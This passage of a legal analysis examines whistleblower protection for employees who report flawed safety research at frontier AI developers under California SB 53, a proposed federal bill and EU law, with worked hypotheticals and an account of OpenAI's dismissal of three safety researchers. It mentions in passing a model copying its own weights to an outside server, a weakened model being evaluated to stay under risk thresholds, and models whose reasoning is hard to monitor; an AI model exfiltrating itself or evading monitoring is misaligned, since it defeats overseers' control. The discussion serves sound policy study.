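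The bill also covers "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This standard does not require a minimum number of casualties, a cause from a set list or a single incident. The model that gave patients dangerous drug doses could easily qualify. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not required a catastrophe for government employees to invoke the same phrase.

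The words "failure to appropriately respond" are new to federal whistleblower law, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete them. They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. The burden is somewhat lighter than they suggest, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation. The worker would need good grounds for thinking the response was inadequate but would not have to prove it.

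Timing is a more serious difficulty. If an engineer discovers a danger and tells a manager the same afternoon, the company has had no chance to respond, so there may not yet be any failure to report. The clause therefore gives the least protection to the earliest internal warnings, when the company could still fix the problem easily.

The remaining ground is a security vulnerability, defined as any lapse in security that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The worker does not have to show that anyone would be hurt. If a company declares the storage of its model weights secure after a faulty penetration test, an employee could report the weakness on this ground alone. The definition is less suited to a model that might copy its own weights to an outside server, because the definition refers to acquisition by a "person".

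### Breaches of the AI Act

Under the Directive, the reporter has to connect the flaw to a duty in the AI Act. For safety research, this is usually a duty that Article 55 places on providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must evaluate their models using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must maintain adequate cybersecurity. Unlike most of the rules discussed here, the duty to evaluate concerns the quality of the research itself. An evaluation that uses outdated or broken methods may breach Article 55 even if the company reports its results truthfully.

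The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI makes these broad duties more specific. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety chapter. Evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, and the code recommends at least 20 business days for testing before release. A signatory must write and implement a safety framework. Before it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a report that documents its risk analysis and justifies accepting the remaining risks. The code covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the last of which SB 53 does not cover.

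The code is voluntary, and breaking it does not automatically break the AI Act. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. But signatories rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, so a broken commitment is good evidence of a breach of Article 55. A careful whistleblower would name both the commitment and the article.

Koivula and Koch add that the Directive covers attempts to get around the law as well as plain violations. For example, a company might evaluate a weakened version of its model to keep the score below a risk threshold. It would have performed an evaluation but defeated the purpose of the duty to evaluate. The Directive excludes certain defense and security matters. A reporter may disclose trade secrets only if this is necessary to expose the breach and serves the public interest.

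### Models that never leave the company

SB 53 clearly covers models used only inside the company, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes the development, storage and use of a model. The federal bill likewise covers the "development, deployment, or use" of AI. The AI Act is much less clear, and Koivula and Koch consider it uncertain whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise only from internal use.

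*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the act covers AI that a company uses only internally. The act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with the software and permissions that make them useful. The act applies to a system once the provider puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU, but to a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the market. On a simple reading, a model that never leaves the company is not subject to the duties in Article 55. The act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

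Pistillo's main reply is that companies rarely use a bare model. To write code or run experiments, a model needs tools, computing power and access to company files, and a company that supplies these builds the model into a system. Under one of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's guidelines also list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

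However, the same recital exempts a provider's own model from these obligations if the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarizes staff meetings would probably qualify, but one that helps build the company's next commercial product seems less likely to.

Two research exemptions further limit what the act covers. The first covers models or systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this narrowly, borrowing from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled experiments from research aimed at a product. Under this interpretation, a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception in the laboratory could be exempt, but an agent that speeds up commercial development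 could not. The second exemption covers research and testing before a system enters service.

Even on Pistillo's reading, the act requires a link to the EU, such as staff using the system in an EU office or someone using its output in the EU. The uncertainty matters because, as Pistillo reports, METR found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The act more clearly applies if the company intends to release the model in the EU. The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development, so an employee can report a defective evaluation before the release.

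### What the reporter has to believe

None of these laws requires the reporter to be right. SB 53 and section 1102.5 require "reasonable cause to believe", and the federal bill covers what a worker "reasonably believes". The Directive protects people who had reasonable cause to believe, when they reported, that their information was true and concerned a covered breach. A reporter can be reasonably mistaken about the law or the facts, as when a suspicious figure turns out to have an innocent explanation, and still be protected.

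A whistleblower can be protected even when he is mistaken about the law, as a California appeal decided in December 2025, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, shows. Manuel Contreras, a forklift driver, learned that he earned less than coworkers who did similar work. He called the state Labor Commissioner's office, where a deputy told him that the company might be breaking the law (HRD, *California court expands whistleblower shield when workers misread pay laws*). His accusation was wrong because the Equal Pay Act forbids unequal pay only on grounds of gender, race or ethnicity (Ettinger, 2025, *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*). The company dismissed him. A jury found for Contreras on his whistleblower claim, the trial judge overrode the verdict, and the Court of Appeal reversed the judge's decision (Plaintiff Magazine, 2026).

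The employee's theory must still rest on an actual law. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* quotes the court's observation that Contreras had pointed to "some legal foundation for his suspicion". A researcher who misreads an ambiguous framework as requiring three trials instead of two would probably have such a foundation, but one who assumes California bans releasing poorly tested models would not, because SB 53 contains no such ban.

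Reasonable cause is an objective standard, so a sincere belief is not enough. In *Veto v. The Boeing Company* (2026), a federal appeals decision that does not bind later courts, the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment for Boeing that was reached without a trial. Christopher Veto had made eight written complaints and about half a dozen spoken ones about a smell of marijuana at work. Investigators found nothing to support any of them, and 14 people who worked near the coworker Veto suspected gave no sign of sharing his suspicion. The court contrasted the case with an earlier one in which other members of the whistleblower's team may also have believed that they were breaking the law, so a jury had to decide whether the report was reasonable.

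"Good faith" is a subjective standard, met if the person honestly held the belief, even on thin evidence. SB 53 applies it to the anonymous internal channel that every large developer must provide, so a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation to use the channel. The ban on retaliation, however, requires reasonable cause. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and have no claim under SB 53's ban. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, will be more generous in one respect when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR reports that it bars retaliation for good-faith reports of any violation of that law.

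A report can also qualify even if the recipient already knows about the problem, which is common when an employee warns the manager who ran the test. *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* concerned a bartender who had complained to a nightclub's owner about unpaid shifts. A lower court ruled that telling a wrongdoing employer about its own conduct was not a protected disclosure. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 covers information the recipient already has (Gibson Dunn, 2023). SB 53 also protects "disclosing information" to a superior, so courts will probably read it the same way.

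### Five flaws under three laws

The table applies these tests to five flaws at a large frontier developer. It assumes that the reporter belongs to the protected group and reports the flaw to a permitted recipient. The EU column also assumes that the company has signed the Code of Practice and, except in the third case, sells the model in the EU.

| Flaw | SB 53 | Federal bill, if enacted | Directive and AI Act |
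|---|---|---|---|
| A published report omits a bad test result | Yes, if the omission makes the report materially misleading | Only if the company left a danger unaddressed or broke federal law | Probably, if the report to the AI Office omits it too |
| A framework promises human review that did not take place | Yes | Usually no | Probably |
| A dangerous-capability test of an internal-only model was invalid | Yes, if the framework required a valid test or other evidence shows a catastrophic danger | Yes, if other evidence shows a danger and the company fails to respond | Unsettled |
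| An AI-written alignment study contains an honest error nobody checked | Doubtful until the company learns of the error | Not for the error alone | Probably, if the company relied on the study to meet Article 55 |
| A researcher thinks the evidence too weak, but colleagues disagree | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no |

The company ran the pathogen trial three times. The gap between the groups exceeded its threshold in one run, and the company published only the other two. A reader would conclude that the model had stayed below the threshold every time. That is a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and it is material because the missing run could have changed the safeguards. The company might reply that it discarded the run for a sound reason, such as volunteers in the comparison group secretly using the model. If that is true, the statement may qualify for the good-faith exemption.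 An employee who did not know the reason could still have had reasonable cause to report the omission, but one who had read a convincing explanation would have a weaker case.

The federal bill contains no general duty to publish honest safety reports. The employee would have to argue that the discarded run revealed a substantial and specific danger and that ordinary safeguards were an inadequate response, or that the company had misled a federal agency or its investors. In the EU, the strength of the employee's case depends on which document left out the run. The Code of Practice requires a full account to the AI Office, but a published summary only where one is needed to assess or mitigate the risk. Omitting the run from the AI Office's report would undermine the company's case that the risk is acceptable, while omitting it from a blog post might not breach any obligation.

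**The missing human review.** Suppose a company's framework promises that a senior scientist will review every risk assessment drafted by an AI agent. Before a release, the scientist is on leave and a second agent approves the draft. This is the clearest of the five cases under SB 53, because the company did not comply with its framework. An employee who reports it need not show that the assessment was wrong or that anyone was in danger. If the transparency report says a scientist reviewed the assessment, the company may also have broken the rule on false statements.

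The same facts would usually not support a protected report under the federal bill, because the broken promise violates only state law. In the EU, the company has failed to implement its safety framework as the code requires, which suggests that it did not assess the risk properly. If the company had not signed the code, the employee would have to show that Article 55 itself required some human check, which is harder to argue.

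A report about the invalid internal test needs more evidence. Suppose a company tests whether a new model can break into computer networks without human help, but a configuration error disconnects the model's tools and it fails every task. The company then gives thousands of copies access to its own systems. The error makes the near-zero score meaningless, but it does not show that the model is dangerous. An engineer who reconnects the tools and sees the model complete several attacks has much better grounds for reporting a catastrophic danger under SB 53. Even without that evidence, the engineer could report a violation if the framework required a working test before extensive internal use, or if the company knowingly included the invalid score in its summary to the Office of Emergency Services.

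Under the federal bill, the engineer could report the danger once the company had failed to respond appropriately. If the company dismissed the first warning, a second would be more clearly protected. In the EU, the result depends on whether the AI Act covers internal models, which is unsettled. The Directive's belief standard should help, because an engineer who relies on the Commission's guidelines or on an argument like Pistillo's has a reasonable basis for thinking that the Act applies, even if a court later disagrees. If the model and everything it produces stay in California, the engineer has little basis for that belief.

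**The unchecked AI-written study.** An AI agent reads 50,000 of a model's conversations, looks for attempts to deceive users and reports a rate of 0.1 percent. The true rate is 4 percent, because the agent misclassified most of the deceptive conversations. Nobody checked a sample, and the company cites the study as evidence that it can keep the model under control. The statement is false but honest. As agents take over more research, courts will probably have to decide whether such a statement is also "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that knows its agents make such mistakes, and could have found this one by reading 100 conversations, has a weak case that it acted reasonably. Its case would be stronger if earlier checks had found the agent reliable.

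Until a court decides, an employee who discovers the error cannot be sure that it is a reportable violation. The employee might be able to report the deception rate as a danger, but only if it indicates a catastrophic risk rather than, say, flattery or invented references. The violation becomes clear only if the company repeats the old figure after a manager has learned of the error, so the first person to report the error has the least certain legal protection.

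The federal bill has a similar weakness, since it covers failures to respond to a danger but doesn't cover errors. The EU rules suit this case better. Article 55 has no exception for good faith, so an employee could argue that an unchecked evaluation falls short of the state of the art, whatever the company intended. This argument works only if the study was part of the company's assessment of systemic risk, so an error in an academic side project would not be a breach.

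In the last case, the company says its safeguards against misuse are adequate because ten testers failed to defeat them in two weeks. One researcher thinks the effort was far too small, and the rest of the team disagrees. This is an ordinary scientific dispute, and the company's statement is probably reasonable because qualified people examined the evidence and accepted it. *Veto* suggests that a court would count the colleagues' views against the researcher.

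But those views should not settle the matter. The people near Veto could smell the air, whereas colleagues on a safety team may not have examined the same data and may want the release to go ahead. The researcher has a stronger case with evidence that others can check, such as a calculation of how many successful attacks ten testers would probably miss, or a successful attack by an eleventh. The case is also stronger if the framework specifies a minimum amount of testing, because the dispute is then about compliance rather than judgment.

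The federal bill would probably not help, since the company could point to the test and the team's discussion as an appropriate response. Under the Directive, the researcher would need reasonable grounds to think the evaluation was weak enough to breach Article 55. The Code of Practice commits signatories to let staff challenge decisions about risk, so punishing the researcher for objecting could conflict with the code even if the objection did not reveal a breach.

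### The dispute over thresholds

Critics of SB 53 think that its danger test will silence early warnings. LawAI notes that the act seems to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too small to raise with the government, while New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The threshold is also hard to apply, because a researcher who discovers a new weakness in a model rarely knows whether it could injure 20 people or 2,000. Researchers who can't tell whether a risk meets the threshold may not report it. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal bill's standard for similar reasons.

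The case for a high threshold is that a low one could make safety research worse. Members of a safety team argue constantly about sample sizes, scoring rules and what a result means. If any such argument could become a legal claim, managers might share data with fewer people and put fewer doubts in writing. Companies might also become more secretive toward the government. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, an analysis published by the law firm Wiley, raises this concern about a proposed Defense Department program that would combine broad reporting of AI vulnerabilities with whistleblower protection. The analysis suggests that contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models.

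These are reasonable worries, but a casualty threshold addresses them poorly because it measures the severity of the feared outcome, not the strength of the evidence. A researcher with a vague fear of a pandemic would meet the threshold, while an engineer who can prove from logs that 30 people are in danger would not. Requiring a specific danger and a reasonable belief is what keeps ordinary disagreements out of court, and the federal bill includes both requirements without a casualty figure. Bullock and Arnold found that existing laws on dangers that involve no rule violation also focus on the seriousness and likelihood of the harm. Government employees have worked under the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, although no court has yet applied it to a dispute over an AI company's safety tests.

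The threshold matters less where an employee can report a violation instead, as in the first two of the five cases, because the employee doesn't have to estimate how many people could be harmed. The threshold matters most for honest errors, for companies with vague frameworks and for harms outside the listed causes. It is also spreading to other states. METR describes the risks covered by the New York and Illinois frontier AI laws, both effective from 1 January 2027, as the same as California's. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to several of the law's definitions every year, starting by that date, but the definition of catastrophic risk is not one of them.

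## Who may receive a report

An engineer with proof that a pathogen trial was defective can still lose legal protection by telling the wrong person. SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act cover reports only to government and to people inside the company, while the Whistleblower Directive also covers some disclosures to the public. The narrower American coverage is a particular problem for safety research, because many of the people best able to judge a flawed test work for outside research organizations.

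### SB 53's four recipients

Under the provision that FindLaw reproduces, a covered employee may take information to any of four recipients:

- California's attorney general.
- A federal authority.
- A person with authority over the employee.
- Another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The employee can choose among these recipients and does not have to warn the company before going to the state. Covered employees may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

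Inside the company, an employee may report to any manager above them, but a colleague qualifies only if they are a covered employee with the power to act on the report. If the engineer mentions the truncated answers to a friend on the sales team, the law does not protect that conversation. A company lawyer or internal auditor may not qualify, because either might be able to investigate the trial without being responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 does not require that responsibility, so it would protect an engineer who told the lawyer about a violation.

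A report made only to an AI agent is probably not protected, because SB 53 lists only persons and employees as internal recipients. An engineer may well report a fault first to the agent that manages the trial, and would then have to repeat the report to a human manager to be sure of protection.

Within state government, the provision names only the attorney general. It omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the developers' confidential risk summaries and accepts incident reports from the public. An employee who reports a violation to the office can rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency, but may have no protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

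The act does not define "federal authority". An agency with power over the matter, such as the FBI, presumably qualifies, but whether Congress does is unsettled. Congress is a federal body with power to investigate, but "authority" more often means an agency that enforces the law, and legislators who want to include Congress usually name it. A covered employee who sends evidence of a danger to a member of Congress therefore takes a legal risk. Section 1102.5 reduces this risk for reports of violations, because it protects people who give information to a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

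A report can go to a permitted recipient and still achieve nothing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a letter to OpenAI in which twenty House Democrats described a possible example. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The executives were permitted recipients under SB 53 because they had authority over the employees.

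### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 is meant to make internal warnings harder to ignore. Every large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report a danger or a violation anonymously. Each month, the company must update the reporter on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

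The quarterly duty matters most when the reporter's manager blocks the report. Suppose the manager of the pathogen trial dismisses the complaint about truncated answers because a correction would delay the release. The directors should still learn of the complaint within about three months. That may be too late to affect the release, since the act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't require the company to wait for the result. The act doesn't require an independent investigator either.

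If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company no longer has to share it with that person, though the act does not forbid sharing it. This exception does not cover a research manager who is neither an officer nor a director.

Anonymity is difficult to maintain in a small research team. The monthly updates require a way to write back to an unidentified person, and a well-designed system can provide one without collecting a name, such as a password-protected inbox. But a report's content often narrows the list of suspects. If only four people opened the trial's logs, a report that quotes those logs came from one of them or from someone they told. The company also has records of who opened each file, and more people see the details through the quarterly reports. LawAI's warning that companies could probably identify the users of these channels therefore seems well founded,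 and the provision does not forbid companies from trying.

A reporter can reduce the risk by leaving out details, but a vague report is harder to investigate. For example, "the biology tests are unreliable" protects the reporter better than "the trial software cuts off long answers," but it may not give an investigator anything specific to check.

### Recipients under the federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, and any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports inside the company to a supervisor or anyone else who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or address the problem. The bill would extend the same protection to people who testify or assist in an official investigation.

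These rules would remove two of SB 53's uncertainties. A worker could report to a single member of Congress without waiting for a committee to open an inquiry, and a worker who told the company's lawyer would not have to show that the lawyer was a covered employee. The bill does not require companies to run an anonymous channel, so it would supplement California's system. The bill also does not list journalists or outside safety organizations as recipients.

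### European channels and public disclosure

The Directive requires most employers with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give the reporter feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Each member state also designates authorities that accept reports from outside the company. The Directive encourages people to report internally first if the employer can deal with the problem and they see no risk of retaliation, but they may go straight to an authority.

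The AI Office is the main authority for general-purpose AI models. It launched its AI Act Whistleblower Tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the Directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act itself. According to the European Commission, the tool is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. They can report in any EU language and attach documents. They can also remain anonymous while they follow the report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox.

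The inbox is especially useful for reports about research. An official who reads that software cut off a model's answers will want to know which version did it, how many answers it affected and where the logs are. The employer does not run the inbox, so a detail that would identify the reporter to colleagues is less dangerous there than in an internal channel. The detail can still expose the reporter if the office repeats it to the company when asking for an explanation.

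The Directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority. People who report anonymously and are later identified by the company also have that protection.

The Directive also protects public disclosure, but only under certain conditions. A person may go public after reporting to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, if no one takes appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. A person may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

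Suppose a company in Paris sells a model that gives complete instructions for making a pathogen, and its published evaluation conceals this. An employee who told a newspaper would have a good argument that the danger was imminent. If the employee's concern were instead that the evaluation had used too few volunteers, they would usually have to report to the AI Office and wait before going to the newspaper.

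The Directive may protect an employee who makes a public accusation more clearly than one who privately asks an outside expert whether the accusation is right. It defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain, and its recitals mention the media, elected officials and civil society organizations as possible routes. Publishing evidence through a safety organization fits that definition, but sending the same evidence to one researcher there for a confidential second opinion may not.

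| Law | Inside the company | Authorities | Legislators | Press or outside safety organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A superior, or a covered employee with power to act | California attorney general; a federal authority | Unsettled for Congress | No |
| Section 1102.5 | A superior, or an employee with power to act | Any government or law enforcement agency | Yes, if a public body is holding an inquiry | No |
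| Federal bill, if enacted | A supervisor, or someone the worker reasonably believes can act | Regulators, law enforcement and the US attorney general | Any member or committee of Congress | No |
| Directive | The employer's internal channel | National authorities; the AI Office | Under the conditions for public disclosure | Public disclosure under conditions; private contact unclear |

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

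The gap for outside organizations became a public issue around 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. Balesni worked on tests for misaligned behavior. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. He says he was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

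OpenAI says the case is about confidentiality. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that an investigation confirmed the three had handled sensitive information outside company procedures. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that in a second statement, on 9 October, the company said the three had violated "clear" policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company also denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not identify the information or the policies in either statement.

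The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) gives more detail, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation. In September, a news article described a new OpenAI model, Astra, whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team reportedly asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, partly through disappearing messages.

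The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reject this account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny that they were the article's source and say it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

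Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models monitorable. The letter says senior leaders knew about this work, and that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before he shared any material. Wang says she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked for that access to be removed, and later opened a sensitive message by accident because the IT department had not removed it. She says she told the executive within minutes.

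It is undisputed that OpenAI dismissed all three and that at least Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with outsiders as part of their work. Whether anyone passed on confidential information is disputed, as is OpenAI's motive. The subject of the alleged leak is also uncertain. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which is not obviously the same as the design of a model. No public evidence shows that the three told an outsider about a flaw in internal safety research.

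In their letter, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, House Democrats call the three "apparent whistleblowers". That label fits neither side's account well. If the researchers are right, they were doing authorized work with outside partners and had not made a whistleblower report. If OpenAI is right, at least one of them shared information without permission, but with a recipient SB 53 does not list. The provision would not protect the communications with outsiders in either case.

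They might still have a claim based on something they said inside the company. If one of them told a manager that the loss of monitorability created a specific catastrophic danger, that report could qualify for protection regardless of what the person later wrote to Greenblatt. The researcher would then have to connect the report to the dismissal. According to the Free Press Journal, the Wall Street Journal described the three as having campaigned internally for AI systems that outsiders can scrutinize. Such general advocacy would not be enough unless it identified a reportable danger or violation.

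The House Democrats sent their letter on 29 October. As Constantin reports, they asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed others for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted it to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. OpenAI had until 13 November to answer, and no reply appears to be public.

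### Whether the law should protect reports to outside experts

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, who commented on the dismissals before the details emerged. Bullock said that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal when they disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organizations, and thought the law probably should not protect them. He added that this did not necessarily make the dismissals right, and he withheld judgment because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom.

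Bullock's quoted remarks do not give his reasons, but there are some good ones. An outside researcher may have no duty to keep the information secret and may work with the company's competitors. Details of a model's design can be worth a great deal to rivals or foreign governments, and a company cannot easily tell a worried employee from a spy. OpenAI had recent cause to think about spying, since the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging its meeting room, according to the Free Press Journal. Employees can also lawfully report a danger to the California Attorney General instead. That office sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, and its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about its incidents.

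Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) draw a different lesson from the dismissals. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, they argue that a company under voluntary rules will share what it likes and hide the rest. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. The company's president then signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an outside evaluator. Two days later, they write, OpenAI dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. As further evidence, they point out that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

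This record is a good reason not to leave disclosure entirely to the company, but it does not establish that employees should be free to choose any outside recipient. A company that gives METR access can limit what METR sees and publishes, whereas an employee's private messages have no such limits. Yet the line between authorized and unauthorized recipients was unusually hard to see at OpenAI. According to Nolan, the company had given both METR and Redwood Research access for six days after the breach, so Greenblatt's organization had been an authorized investigator. The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

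The case for some protection is stronger for research flaws than for most kinds of misconduct. An employee who suspects that a test is invalid often needs a second opinion before accusing anyone, and colleagues may have a stake in the release. LawAI observes that the attorney general's office still needs access to specialist expertise, so government lawyers may not be able to provide that opinion. An outside evaluator might quickly see that the employee has misunderstood the test, which would spare both the company and the state a mistaken report.

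Other laws set limits on protection. The Directive generally requires workers to try to involve an authority or have a reason not to. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act can protect a disclosure to almost anyone if the worker acts reasonably, does not seek personal gain and meets further conditions, such as having already told the employer. A tribunal considers who received the information, so a British worker who gave a file to a respected evaluator would have a better case than one who posted it online.

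American law protects some disclosures to the press by government employees. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' missions despite a hijacking warning. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covered him because it generally does not limit who may receive an unclassified disclosure, unless another statute forbids the release. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same danger standard but protects disclosures only to listed recipients.

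Lawmakers could add a narrow category to the list of permitted recipients, such as approved evaluators with a legal duty of confidentiality. This would address most trade-secret concerns and still give employees access to expert judgment. It would not help someone who wanted to warn the public, and the government would have to decide which evaluators to approve.

### Jacob Coxon's public warning

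Jacob Coxon went directly to the public. He resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher, gave up his equity, and posted a warning on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

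Coxon used no legal whistleblower channel, and SB 53 would not have protected his post, because he had already left the company, social media is not a permitted recipient, and a general prediction is not evidence of a specific danger. He also needed protection less than someone with a leaked test log, since he could describe what AI researchers believe without revealing a model's design or an unpublished result. His former colleagues took a different risk by posting while they still worked for Anthropic, and SB 53 would not have helped them if the company had punished them for it.

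Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had responded to the warning by calling for urgent action. Their proposals included a special session, a select committee on AI, a mandatory "kill switch" and a pause in advanced AI development. But Solender found little urgency among the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers, and many Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat on a House committee thought Coxon was wrong and said extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

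A report about the pathogen trial would be easier to test than Coxon's prediction, because an investigator could rerun the software and count the missing words. But it would be much harder to make in public, because the logs that prove the fault are confidential.

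## Protection against retaliation and silencing contracts

An employer that dismisses a worker over a protected disclosure breaks the law, but the worker usually has to prove this afterwards, without a salary and while the company holds most of the evidence. The rules on who must prove what therefore decide many cases. A contract can also stop an employee from reporting if they believe they would lose their shares by speaking.

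### How a worker wins or loses a retaliation claim

A worker who claims retaliation has to show that they made a protected disclosure and that the employer knew or suspected it. A safety researcher's employer can argue that finding faults in tests is part of the job, so reporting them is not a protected disclosure. Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that American states do not consistently protect such "duty speech". California's section 1102.5 expressly protects it. SB 53 does not mention job duties, but it covers only people responsible for handling the risks they report, so it would protect almost nothing if duty speech were excluded.

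Anonymity makes the employer's knowledge harder to prove, because an engineer who used the anonymous channel must show that the company worked out who sent the report. Section 1102.5 makes this easier by also protecting workers who the employer believes have reported or may report, while SB 53's ban mentions only actual disclosures.

Harm is easier to prove after a dismissal than after a quiet change of duties. The federal bill's ban on retaliation covers dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting, harassment and any other discrimination in the terms of work. SB 53 forbids retaliation without defining it. A researcher who loses access to a model may be unable to work even at full pay, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as retaliation.

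The worker must then connect the harm to the report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the worker to show that the disclosure was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the harm, but not that it was the main reason. Useful evidence includes good performance reviews before the report, messages between managers, and examples of colleagues who made no report and kept their jobs despite the same conduct.

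The federal bill applies the same test by borrowing the procedures of AIR21, an aviation law passed in 2000. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also uses this test, which the US Supreme Court considered in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote supposedly independent research for the bank UBS and said its traders had pressed him to slant it. UBS dismissed him soon after he told a supervisor. The court held unanimously that he did not have to prove UBS meant to retaliate. Even so, in February 2025, 13 years after his dismissal, an appeals court set aside his jury verdict for the second time because of a fault in the judge's instructions to the jury.

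Once the worker has shown that their report was a contributing factor in the employer's action, the employer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. This is a much higher standard than "more likely than not". Even a company that had a good reason for the dismissal must show that it would have acted on that reason if the worker had never reported anything.

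SB 53 copies this rule almost word for word from the rule for section 1102.5. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), an employers' guide, notes that the California Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson said a supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint in shades nobody had ordered, so the company would not have to buy it back. PPG said it dismissed him for poor sales. Some courts had applied an older test that would have required Lawson to prove that this explanation was a pretext, but the California Supreme Court held that he did not have to.

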